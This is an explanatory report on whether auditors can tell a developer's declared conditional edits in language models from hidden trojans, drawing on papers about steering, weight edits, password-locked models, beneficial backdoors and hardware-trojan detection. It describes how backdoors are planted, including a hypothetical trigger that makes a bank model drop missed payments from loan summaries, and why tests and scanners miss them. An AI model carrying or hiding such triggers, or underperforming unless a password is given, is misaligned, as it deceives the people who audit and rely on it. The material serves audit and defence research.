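# Can an Auditor Tell a Developer's Declared Conditional Edits from Hidden Trojans in a Model's Internals?

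## What would it mean to certify a model's conditional behaviour?

A large language model reads text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers often want a model to act differently in different circumstances. For example, they may want it to refuse a class of requests, unlock a feature for customers who hold a key, or answer a secret prompt in a way that proves who trained it. Each of these conditional behaviours has a trigger, which is the condition, and a payload, which is what the model does when the condition holds.

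An attacker who plants a hidden weakness works with the same two parts. A glossary of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a trojan as a malicious, hard-to-detect modification that changes what a model does when the attacker gives a signal. It adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would grow suspicious. Unlike the attacker, the developer declares the edit. An auditor who certifies the model has to decide whether that declaration is true and complete.

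Suppose a bank buys a model to answer customers' messages and summarise loan applications for staff. The supplier declares two conditional behaviours. The model refuses to give investment advice (a topic refusal), and when a prompt contains a secret key, it replies with a fixed sentence that identifies the supplier (an ownership mark). The model also has a third, undeclared behaviour. If a loan application contains the phrase "amber finch harbour", the summary leaves out the applicant's missed payments. Someone at the supplier, or someone who tampered with its training data, planted this behaviour. The bank doesn't know about it and hires an auditor.

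### Where a conditional behaviour sits

An auditor can examine two kinds of numbers in a model, its weights and its activations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, describes weights as the "fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour". They are stored in large tables and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations exist only while the model processes a prompt, and they change with the prompt. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them with its own weights. The activations are the vectors along the way, which *Weight Oracles* (2026) calls the model's internal "states" during one forward pass.

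Developers mostly install new behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. This changes the model's weights. If W is one table of weights in the suspect model and W_ref is the same table in a reference model that the auditor trusts, the weight delta ΔW = W − W_ref is the total change that fine-tuning made to that table. Most of that change usually concerns the ordinary task.

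In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The backdoored versions did the same, except that a short prefix, such as "Quartz ledger:", made them agree with the user's mistake. For a working backdoor, the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the model agrees with the mistake, was close to 100%. Without the prefix, the models still answered about 88% of questions correctly, no worse than before, so a user who never typed it would see ordinary behaviour.

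A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the activations at run time, usually with a steering vector v. At some layer, the code that serves the model replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and the output shifts towards whatever v represents, such as refusal. To make the behaviour conditional, the code adds v only when a test on the activations is positive, for instance when they indicate that the prompt is about investments. If the bank's supplier built the topic refusal this way, an auditor with a perfect copy of the weights would find no trace of it in them, and the same would be true of a trojan. Microsoft, announcing a scanner for backdoored models, describes a language model as weights plus the code that runs them, and warns that attackers can tamper with either. Malware scanners normally check the code, but steering only adds a list of numbers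 to the activations, so a malware scanner would probably not flag it. A declaration therefore has to cover the serving code as well as the weights file.

### Conformity and completeness

A declaration can be written as a list of pairs (T₁, P₁), (T₂, P₂) and so on, where Tᵢ is the set of inputs that meet a condition and Pᵢ is the payload promised for them. The auditor then has two jobs:

- Conformity: for each pair, the payload Pᵢ appears when the input belongs to Tᵢ and stays away when it does not.
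- Completeness: no other planted condition changes what the model does.

Checking conformity for the bank's refusal is laborious but familiar work. The auditor writes a few thousand requests for investment advice, some of them disguised, and a few thousand near misses about savings accounts and mortgage rates, then counts the refusals in each set. For the ownership mark, the supplier gives the auditor the key, and the auditor pastes it into a range of prompts. "Investment advice" has no sharp boundary, so the supplier and the auditor may disagree about a customer who asks whether to pay off a mortgage or buy shares. Strictly, conformity is also a claim about many inputs, but the auditor knows where to find those inputs and can sample from them, and a bank can accept a refusal that works 99% of the time.

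An auditor has no such place to sample from when testing completeness. A single counterexample refutes it, but no number of clean replies can establish it. An auditor who draws a million prompts at random and sees no misbehaviour can be 95% confident that the rate of misbehaviour is below about three in a million, but only for prompts drawn the same way. The attacker chooses the prompt, so a payload that ordinary customers would meet once in a trillion messages appears every time the attacker types the trigger phrase. Microsoft similarly calls testing for known behaviours "relatively straightforward" and assurance against unknown manipulation the more critical challenge.

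Security engineers have long wanted both halves. SEBoK's *System Security*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, calls for systems that deliver "intended and only intended behaviors and outcomes", where "only" expresses the completeness half.

It is hard to say which conditions the "only" should cover. A model that replies in French to a French question shows conditional behaviour too, and nobody would expect a supplier to declare it. Limiting completeness to *planted* conditions solves this in principle, but whether a condition was planted depends on what the trainers intended, and the weights do not record that. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting trojans in AI models, describes a similar problem in practice, where a network that keeps misclassifying one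 category may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes the closest published version of the auditor's whole task, which it calls "update review". A team has a base model it trusts, a fine-tuned version of that model, and a brief of a few sentences on what the fine-tuning should change. The reviewer looks for anything security-relevant that the brief does not cover. Bulut assumes that the brief is correct. The task limits completeness to changes that were made since the trusted base and that matter for security, and both limits seem sensible. Under them, the bank's auditor can ignore an increased use of bullet points, but a summary that omits missed payments counts as security-relevant under any interpretation.

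### Why the auditor cannot guess the phrase

Establishing completeness by testing every possible phrase would take years, even for short phrases. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and each word of "amber finch harbour" is one token. There are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token phrases. At a million tests a second, an optimistic rate given that each test runs the model, the search takes 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years. It would take longer for longer phrases or a larger vocabulary, such as the 262,144 tokens of the model that Bulut studied.

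| Trigger length | 50,000 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.05 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 42 minutes | 19 hours |
| 3 tokens | 4 years | 570 years |
| 4 tokens | 200,000 years | 150 million years |

Auditors get far less time than the four years it would take to test every three-token phrase. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluations should get at least 20 business days under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that outside evaluators of two recent Claude models had about a week. Those evaluators were looking for dangerous capabilities, not trojans, but a trojan audit would have about the same amount of time. Testing around the clock at a million phrases a second would cover 1.9% of the three-token phrases in four weeks and half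 a percent in one week.

The sum is too pessimistic in one respect, because Microsoft found that backdoors in language models are fuzzy. A fragment of the true trigger often sets off the payload, and in some models a single token is enough. If "finch" alone worked on the bank's model, an auditor could find it in a fraction of a second by trying each token on its own. An auditor searching for a backdoor might get lucky in this way, but a certificate cannot depend on it, because the attacker may have trained the model to respond only to the full phrase.

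In other respects the estimate is far too low. It assumes the auditor tests each phrase in only one prompt. The bank's trigger has no visible effect unless the prompt is a loan application from someone who has missed payments, and even then the auditor must notice that a plausible summary is missing a line. Testing each phrase in a thousand different prompts would take four thousand years instead of four. A trigger also need not be a phrase. Reese and colleagues point to attacks triggered by an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, and nobody has a list of all the concepts and contexts to test.

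### What an auditor may hold

Everything so far assumed an auditor who can only ask the model questions. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) classify auditors by their level of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word or certain activations. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the full system, including weights and activations, and fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This is separate from the other three because, in their account, a complete copy of the weights does not let an auditor evaluate the training data.

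Reading the weights is attractive because, as Bulut argues, they determine what the model does on every input, while a test shows only what it does on the inputs someone tried. The mechanism that drops missed payments from a summary is in the bank's file even when nobody types the phrase, so an auditor might find the effect without knowing the trigger. Bulut presents this as a reason to try reading weights, not as proof that it works better than running the model. White-box access also helps with conformity. For Charnock and colleagues, this access includes changing a model's internal states as well as viewing them, so the auditor can suppress the activations that seem to carry the refusal and check that the refusal goes away.

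An auditor benefits from having a reference model as well as the suspect model's weights. In both Bulut's and Khilar's set-ups, the auditor has the suspect's base model and some clean fine-tunes of it, which show what an innocent weight delta looks like (Khilar needs five). Subtracting the base weights from the suspect's removes everything the two models share and isolates the update. But if the trigger "amber finch harbour" was already in the base model, it cancels out too, and the delta looks clean. The auditor can therefore certify only the update, and has to assume that the base model is clean.

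The auditor could search the bank model's fine-tuning data for summaries that omit missed payments, without needing to know the phrase. How much this search can reveal depends on what the supplier discloses. At the minimal level that Charnock and colleagues describe, the auditor learns which topics the data covered and excluded. At the comprehensive level, the auditor learns how the developer assembled the data and can run controlled queries on it. Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about relying on either, because organisations that buy models often have little or no view of the training data, and modern systems train on too much of it for anyone to check every sample.

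### Three verdicts

An auditor can end the report with any of three one-sentence conclusions that sound alike but make very different claims.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and give sample wording for each. They say that an audit at the lowest level cannot detect intentional concealment. After three weeks of black-box testing at that level, an auditor might write that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". How much such a verdict should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose the bank's auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that the model hides a three-token trigger, and spends the four weeks above testing 1.9% of the phrases. Finding nothing lowers that suspicion only to 9.8%.

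"None of this class present" is a claim about the model, within stated limits. To support it, an auditor needs an exact description of the class and a method that either checks every member or has a known miss rate. Some classes are small enough to test completely. Trying every one-token trigger in each of a thousand standard loan applications takes 50 million tests, or 50 seconds at the assumed speed. Two-token triggers in the same applications take about a month. An auditor who did both could rule out those triggers in those thousand applications, provided the check for a doctored summary works, but could not rule out a longer trigger such as "amber finch harbour". Brundage and colleagues' wording for their third level is similarly bounded, though it concerns training runs rather than triggers: "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold".

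The bank wants the third sentence, "only the declared behaviours present". NIST's guidance on secure systems engineering similarly aims to ensure that "only authorized system behaviors and outcomes occur". This verdict covers every class at once, including kinds of trigger that nobody has thought of yet. None of Brundage and colleagues' model conclusions goes that far. Their fourth level, which they judged infeasible in January 2026, aims at the kind of confidence that arms-control treaties require. Even there, they allow for evasion techniques unknown to the checks' designers.

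Even a flawless trigger-finder would not be enough to certify a model. It would find two secret phrases in the bank's model, the supplier's key and "amber finch harbour". Both are rare strings that switch on a fixed change in behaviour, and nothing in the weights shows which one is authorized. The auditor can tell them apart only by checking each against the declaration, which must state the key and its payload exactly. The supplier has a good reason not to write these down, because anyone who learns the key can try to remove the ownership mark.

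## How do developers build conditional behaviour on purpose?

The bank's supplier could make its model refuse to give investment advice by adding a rule to the code that runs the model, or by changing the weights so that the model itself refuses. For features that only some customers may use, it could also require a key to unlock the behaviour. Researchers have published working versions of all three methods, and the auditor's job is quite different for each.

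### A rule in the serving code

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced the version that is easiest to follow, known as CAST. A model steered towards refusal on every prompt turns down harmful requests, but in one of their examples it also refused to name two countries that use the euro. CAST first checks what kind of prompt the model is reading:

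h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

As in ordinary steering, h is the activation, v is the steering vector (here called the "behaviour vector") and α is its strength. The condition vector c is a direction that activations tend to take for one category of prompt, and proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The function f equals 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, so the code adds αv only when the similarity exceeds θ.

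Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two. Let h = (3, 4), c = (1, 0), v = (0, −1), α = 2 and θ = 0.5.

1. The part of h that lies along c is (3, 0).
2. The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (3, 0) is (3 × 3 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 3) = 0.6.
3. Since 0.6 is above 0.5, f equals 1.
4. The code adds 2 × (0, −1), and the activation becomes (3, 2).

An activation of (1, 4) would score only 0.24 and pass through unchanged. The formula compares h with its own projection, so (−3, 4) also scores 0.6 and sets off the rule, even though it points away from c. An auditor who assumed that the rule fires only on activations pointing along c would miss part of the trigger.

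To find v, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers, then took the direction that best separated the two sets of activations. They found c in the same way from 4,050 harmful and 4,050 harmless prompts. An automated search then chose the layer, the threshold, and whether to add v above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, it chose layer 7 and a rule that adds v when the similarity is *below* 0.048.

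They tested the result on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The figures below are refusal rates before and after steering, for models from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Developers can join several conditions with "or", or reverse the comparison so that the model refuses everything except one topic. They can also subtract v instead of adding it, which takes a single minus sign in the code and stops the model from refusing a category it used to refuse.

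This is about as transparent as a conditional behaviour can be to an auditor who gets the serving code, because the test is a line of the program. The auditor can log every time the test fires or switch it off. But nobody can tell from 4,096 numbers and a threshold of 0.048 that a rule concerns investment advice, so the auditor still has to run prompts through the model and see which ones trigger the rule.

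Later methods make the test less clear-cut. *GAPS* (2026) describes a successor, DSAS, that scales the steering with the strength of the unwanted behaviour, while GAPS's own method gives each coordinate of h its own gate. *ALTSTEER* (2026) lists several more, including AlphaSteer, which learns how much to steer each input under a constraint meant to leave benign prompts alone. When steering fades in gradually, a developer can no longer describe the trigger as a set that each input is either in or out of, as the declaration in the bank example does.

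### Where the rule fires by mistake

A 2% refusal rate on harmless prompts suggests that CAST's rule matches its label, but those prompts were ordinary instructions, most of them far from the boundary. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested steering close to the boundary, where mistakes are more likely.

They started from 15,314 harmful prompts and eight openly available models, and collected cases in which a model had given usable harmful help. After automatic filtering, ranking and a manual check, they kept 50 such failures per model, 400 in all. For each failure, they generated 29 related prompts. Nineteen restate the harmful request in other words, in French or Spanish, or with spelling mistakes. Five keep the structure of the request but make it innocent, and five reuse its alarming words in an innocent question. A well-repaired model should refuse the original prompt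 and the nineteen restatements, and answer the other ten.

They ran four steering methods on four of the models. The table shows the results for CAST before and after steering, and the change in score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge.

| Model | Harmful neighbours refused | Benign neighbours answered | MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1% → 82.5% | 98.6% → 82.4% | −3.44 |
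| Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 67.5% | 99.2% → 91.4% | −1.16 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.07 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% | −0.52 |

On Llama 8B, the general score barely changed, yet the steered model refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and that it had answered before steering. Steering without a condition did far worse, and Gemma 4B answered only 28.4% of such requests. The mistakes also differed by model, with CAST reacting mostly to alarming words on Gemma and mostly to the form of the request on Llama.

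These numbers depend on how well each method is tuned and on an automatic refusal detector that agreed with human judges 92.6% of the time, but neither seems likely to account for a 26-point drop. The trigger that a developer declares ("harmful requests") covers a different set of prompts from the trigger that the code implements (whatever crosses the threshold), and a general benchmark can miss the difference entirely. If the bank's supplier used CAST, the model might refuse a customer who only wants to know what the word "dividend" means. That refusal isn't a trojan, because nobody planted it. But an auditor who finds it sees an undeclared condition that changes the model's behaviour, and has to work out where it came from.

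### Refusal written into the weights

A run-time rule adds computing time to every reply, and it is lost if someone copies the weights without the code. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, put the same sort of refusal into the weights. They reused Lee and colleagues' categories: crime planning, hate speech, health advice, legal opinions and sexual content.

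Kasliwal and colleagues first look for the parts of the model that matter most for refusing. Each layer has thousands of output channels, which contribute separately to the activations. The researchers feed the model a harmful prompt followed by the opening of a refusal, then the same prompt followed by the opening of a helpful answer. They estimate how much each channel contributes to the difference in what the model predicts next, and keep the top 15% or 20% of channels. This "circuit" holds less than 5% of the model's parameters.

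They then fine-tune two copies of the model on harmful prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, and let only the weights in the circuit change. Subtracting one copy from the other gives a direction, which they scale and add to the original weights θ₀:

θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

Suppose one weight is 0.40 in the original model, 0.46 in the refusing copy and 0.38 in the complying copy. Subtracting the complying value from the refusing value gives 0.08. Multiplying that by α = 1.5 gives 0.12, so the weight in the released model is 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52. The result is an ordinary weights file that runs on unmodified software.

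Across six models and five categories, the edited versions refused between 14% and 93% of harmful prompts, compared with 1% to 65% before the edit. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed below 13% in all but one case. The edit worked best where the model already had some internal representation of the category. On Gemma 3 4B, refusals of crime prompts rose from 34.8% to 90.8%. The edit was harder to make work for legal opinions, probably the category closest to the bank's investment advice, where refusals on Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 4.4% to 42.6%. CAST gave erratic results in the same tests, and one small model using it refused 48.6% of harmless prompts. These results come from a single training run per setting, so small differences mean little.

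The condition exists only in how the edited weights respond to the activations that certain prompts produce, so an auditor will find no condition vector, threshold or line of code to log. An auditor who also has the original model can see from the weight delta exactly which weights changed, which is why Kasliwal and colleagues call the edit "fully auditable at the parameter level".

That claim is fair about where the edit is, but much weaker about what the edit does. In the paper's own experiments, Llama 3.1 8B with only the crime edit was tested on a separate set of unsafe requests. It also refused 90% of the health prompts, up from 50%, and all of the legal ones, up from 65%. The circuits for different categories overlap heavily. By the paper's measure, about 73% of the channels chosen for one category also serve another. The declaration "refuses to help plan crimes" would be true of this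 model but would leave out most of what changed. The extra refusals may well be welcome in a safety edit, but the bank would want to know about them.

They also repeated the edit on the channels that had scored lowest, with everything else the same. On Llama, this raised refusal on crime prompts from 42.2% to 65.0%, compared with 83.6% when they edited the refusal circuit. On Gemma 3 4B, refusal on hate speech reached 87.0%, compared with 91.0% for the refusal circuit. Edits outside the refusal circuit can therefore also produce refusal, so an auditor can't infer much about what an edit does from which weights it changes.

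### Behaviour behind a key

The developer of a key-gated model tells everyone what the locked feature is but gives the key that triggers it only to authorised users. Early versions put the key in the prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when a password appeared and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote code like a 1-billion-parameter model.

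The researchers built these models to test auditing methods, and noted their resemblance to backdoored ones. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the hidden ability without the password. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Unlocking one skill could also unlock others that sat behind different passwords. Fine-tuning would help the bank's auditor less, because the bank's model already summarises loan applications well. The trojan takes something away in rare cases, so there is no missing skill for an example to restore.

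In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a key to control access to knowledge, such as medical advice that only doctors should get. They trained the model to prefer a detailed answer when the key was present and a refusal when it was not. They write that the key "is designed as a backdoor trigger". It consists of ten random tokens, which the authorized user places in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible keys. An auditor could not realistically guess "amber finch harbour", and this legitimate key is even harder to guess.

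Keys in prompts leak, and Greenblatt and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can get around them. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a list of swaps as the key, with nothing in the prompt. The swaps exchange certain components between layers, involving about 5% of the weights. The weights keep their values, but in their new positions they form a second model with extra abilities.

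Rearranging a finished model's weights would wreck it, so developers train both arrangements together from the start, so that each becomes a competent language model. They then teach the private material to the keyed arrangement alone, changing only the swappable weights and penalising any change in the public arrangement's behaviour. In a test with 400 invented facts and a 180-million-parameter model, the keyed arrangement recalled every fact and the public one recalled none. A partial key was useless until more than 90% of the swaps were right. For a 650-million-parameter model, the whole key takes up about 13 kilobytes.

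The bank's declaration describes each trigger as a set of inputs, which doesn't fit this design, because the trigger here is a rearrangement of the weights. On these results, an auditor could put any question to the public arrangement and see no sign of the private facts. Private training does leave the swappable weights with slightly unusual sizes, and a simple detector picked them out with an F1 score of 54%, where 100% would mean no misses and no false alarms. The detector could not recover the swaps themselves. El Feghali and colleagues tried only three kinds of attack, on small models, and offer no proof of security, so a better-equipped auditor might get further. They name TrojanNet, a 2020 system, as their closest predecessor. It hid a secret image-recognition network inside another network by the same kind of rearrangement.

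The experiment also suggests that the circuit edits above could hide a lot even though they touch less than 5% of a model, since 5% of a rather small model was enough for 400 facts and a second way of behaving.

Other designs keep the lock outside the released weights. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) uses no secret key. The service checks which features a customer has paid for, then attaches adapters (small sets of additional weights) that make the model refuse the rest. With the adapters attached, the model refused locked features 100% of the time, and its performance on unlocked features fell by at most 7%. Simply adding several adapters together produced a model that answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry", so *Locket* scales the combined adapter back to be no stronger than the strongest single one. Four lockable features give sixteen combinations, each a slightly different model,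 so an auditor who tests one customer's version leaves fifteen untested.

Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, scrambles the model's final activations unless the user has the key for the right role. In small tests, the correct key unlocked 91% to 96% of prompts and a wrong key unlocked at most 10%. The scrambling made the models about 40% slower, and the lock works only while the scrambling code stays in place.

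Developers can also derive the key from a machine's hardware. In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to work accurately only with a pattern derived from the owner's hardware. On a standard ten-class image dataset, one classifier was right 94.13% of the time with the pattern and 6.02% without it. The second figure is below the 10% expected from random guessing because Yang and colleagues trained the classifier to give wrong answers without the pattern.

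### The case for open backdoors

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, make the most direct argument that developers should use backdoors deliberately. They describe a useful backdoor by three parts: a trigger T, an activation mechanism A that detects it, and a utility function U, which is the behaviour the developer wants. Their benchmark covers four tasks, each with a marker in the system prompt as its trigger:

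- *Safety:* the model refuses harmful requests.
- *Style:* it opens its answers with a fixed, friendly phrase.
- *Access control:* it gives privileged medical answers instead of a disclaimer.
- *Identity:* it replies with a fixed line naming its owner, much like the bank supplier's ownership mark.

For each task, they fine-tuned four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without. In fourteen of the sixteen combinations of model and task, the trigger then produced the behaviour every time. The two exceptions were both on Gemma 2 9B, where the trigger worked 94% of the time for style and 82% for access control. Without the trigger, the behaviour appeared in at most 4% of cases. On two of the models, ten to twenty triggered examples were enough, and training took a few minutes.

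The behaviours mostly survived further training on general instructions, but training on code weakened some of them. Combining all four in one model worked well for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In Gemma, access control became much less reliable when combined with the other three. An auditor who confirmed each declared behaviour in a separate copy of the model would have missed this drop in reliability.

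The argument for auditability is roughly that a trigger has a name and does one thing, and anyone who knows it can turn it on and off and measure what changes. By contrast, the argument goes, asking a model in plain language to behave safely gives uneven results, and general safety training affects the model's behaviour everywhere. Li and colleagues want beneficial triggers, unlike an attacker's, to be transparent and meaningful, and they say that "intent and governance" determine whether a backdoor is a threat or a safety feature.

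This is convincing evidence of conformity, and the bank's auditor could repeat these measurements in an afternoon if given the marker for each declared behaviour. It is weak evidence of completeness, because a model that passed every test could still contain a fifth, undeclared trigger. Transparency is also limited, since in Li and colleagues' set-up the model's owner controls the triggers and end users can't see them. They list as future work tools that would identify which triggers a model contains and check them against declared policies.

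### The same form

Li and colleagues write every beneficial backdoor as a single rule, where f is the original model:

f′(x) = U(x) if A(T, x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise

Yang and colleagues compare their lock to an if-else statement in a program, and the formula for CAST also tests a condition to decide whether to add something. The bank's trojan can be described as an if-else statement just as easily.

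| Conditional behaviour | Test | Change | Where the test is |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, from Lee and colleagues | Activation is close enough to c | Add αv | Serving code |
| Circuit edit, from Kasliwal and colleagues | Prompt resembles a harmful category | Refuse | Spread through the weights |
| Medical access, from Liu and colleagues | Ten-token key in the system prompt | Answer instead of refusing | Weights |
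| Feature lock, from He and colleagues | Customer has not paid | Attach refusal adapters | Account system |
| Second arrangement, from El Feghali and colleagues | User applies the swaps | Recall private facts | Outside the model |
| The bank's trojan | "amber finch harbour" in an application | Leave out missed payments | Weights |

Developers want the same qualities in a trigger as attackers do. Liu and colleagues chose random tokens so that ordinary users would never type them by accident and outsiders could not guess them. Li and colleagues count it as a success when a behaviour does not appear without its trigger and survives later training. El Feghali and colleagues treat the faint trace that their method leaves in the weights as a flaw, and suggest ways to reduce it. A trigger that is rare, hard to guess, durable and difficult to see in the weights could therefore belong to either a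 product feature or a trojan.

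## How do chip engineers search a design for trojans, and how far do their guarantees reach?

Chip engineers have worked on a version of the bank's problem for about two decades. Few companies design a whole chip themselves. Most buy ready-made circuit designs, called intellectual property (IP) cores, for jobs such as encryption or networking, and wire them together. The vendor often delivers only a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires between them, without the source code. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (Haider, Jin and van Dijk, 2016) defines a hardware trojan as malicious circuitry that the core doesn't need to meet its specification. Like a trojan in a language model, it usually has a trigger and a payload.

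Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers write in *Integrity at Every Link* that nobody has conclusively documented a hardware trojan in the field. Whether the nearest cases count as trojans depends on what the maker declared. In *DeTrust*, Zhang, Yuan and Xu describe how two researchers found a hidden key that gave access to the configuration of a military-grade chip. The company replied that it used the key for failure analysis. *DeTrust* points out that "backdoor" means an undocumented way in.

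### Why random tests miss the trigger

The simplest search feeds the design random inputs and checks the outputs. Suppose a trojan fires when 32 wires carry one particular pattern of zeros and ones. There are 2³² patterns, about 4.3 billion, so a million random tests have about a one in 4,300 chance of hitting the right one. In *Defeating UCI* (2011), Sturton, Hicks and colleagues gave the general rule that one random test exposes an n-bit trigger with probability 1/2ⁿ. Each extra wire halves the chance, and the attacker can easily add wires.

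A trigger can also depend on time. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, by Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, describes a "ticking timebomb" that goes off after 2⁴⁰ clock cycles. A finished chip running at a billion cycles a second would reach that count in 18 minutes. Engineers test designs in simulation, which is far slower, and at 10,000 cycles a second the same count would take three and a half years.

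The arithmetic so far is the same as for "amber finch harbour". But a netlist is easier to analyze than a weights file, because every gate computes a known function of a few bits. Engineers can therefore look for circuitry that behaves like a dormant trojan without knowing what triggers it.

### Logic that never did anything

Hicks and colleagues made the first attempt in 2010 with unused circuit identification (UCI). They reasoned that an attacker must keep the trojan inactive during testing, so the trojan should be among the parts of the circuit that the tests never needed. UCI works in four steps:

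1. Read the design and list every pair of wires (s, t) where data can flow from s to t.
2. Add tracking logic that records whether s and t ever carry different values.
3. Run the test suite in simulation.
4. Flag the logic between any pair that never differed.

If s and t were equal in every test, the design would have passed the same tests with a plain wire in place of everything between them.

For example, let s be the bit that indicates whether a program has administrator rights. A trojan replaces s with t = s OR k, where k becomes 1 only after a secret sequence of instructions. In testing, k is always 0, so t always equals s, and UCI flags the OR gate. It also flags harmless logic that the tests did not exercise, such as a circuit for handling a rare error. Hicks and colleagues dealt with these false positives by removing all flagged hardware and having software do its work when needed.

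### Circuits that UCI clears

Sturton and colleagues (Hicks among them) then asked whether a trojan could avoid being dead weight in this sense. To search for one by computer, they needed definitions precise enough for a program to check. They divided a circuit's inputs into ordinary inputs and trigger inputs, and defined four terms:

- *Trigger condition:* the trigger inputs carry one specific, predetermined value.
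- *Admissible circuit:* it has exactly one trigger condition and at least one ordinary input, and the trigger inputs have no effect on the output unless the condition holds.
- *Obviously malicious circuit:* switching only the trigger inputs to the trigger value can change the output.
- *Stealthy circuit:* UCI flags no part of it, provided that the test suite contains every possible input outside the trigger condition.

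An admissible circuit passes ordinary testing, because without the trigger it does exactly what it should. A stealthy one also passes UCI if the tests are thorough enough, because each pair of connected wires differs on at least one harmless input.

The program searched small circuits, mostly of up to three gates, and found 2,317 that were admissible, obviously malicious and stealthy. These circuits computed 75 different functions, out of the 256 with that number of inputs that could be admissible and obviously malicious. Sturton and colleagues added one such circuit to Leon3, an open-source processor, using twelve extra lines of code. An ordinary program could then use secret instructions to take full control of the machine. The altered processor passed the official certification tests for its type, and UCI did not flag the attack. They had to add their trigger instruction to the test suite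 once, because UCI would otherwise have flagged wires whose values never changed. An attacker could avoid this step by picking an instruction that the tests already contain. Several natural repairs to UCI also failed.

They also noticed that UCI becomes less effective at finding trojans as testing becomes more thorough. A single test in which s and t differ clears the logic between them, so each new test can only remove flags. More tests also make it more likely that someone sets off the trojan by accident, but with a long trigger the chance is still negligible.

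Their most useful argument for an auditor concerns a single AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. They write that without context there is "no meaningful way to classify this circuit as benign or malicious". The gate is a security feature in a safe that needs two keys, but a backdoor if one input means "secret code received" and the output unlocks the processor.

The definition of "obviously malicious" avoids this problem only because, in an admissible circuit, the trigger inputs do nothing else. Without that restriction, the definition would cover nearly everything, since any useful input sometimes changes the output. Sturton and colleagues think a realistic trojan might well use ordinary inputs as its trigger, and recognising it would then require knowing what the circuit is supposed to do. A complete specification would be enough, because anything outside it would count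 as malicious, but a test suite is only a partial specification. Sturton and colleagues therefore asked anyone proposing a new detector to name the class of trojans it covers and justify why that class is enough.

The bank's auditor faces the same problem with the supplier's key and "amber finch harbour".

### Inputs that never matter

In 2013, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, in *VeriTrust*, shifted attention from unused logic to unused inputs. Their method depends less on how the attacker happened to arrange the gates. Take a circuit that should output 1 only when d₁ and d₂ are both 1. A trojan adds two trigger inputs, t₁ and t₂, and changes the function when both are 1:

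| d₁, d₂ | t₁t₂ = 00 | t₁t₂ = 01 | t₁t₂ = 10 | t₁t₂ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

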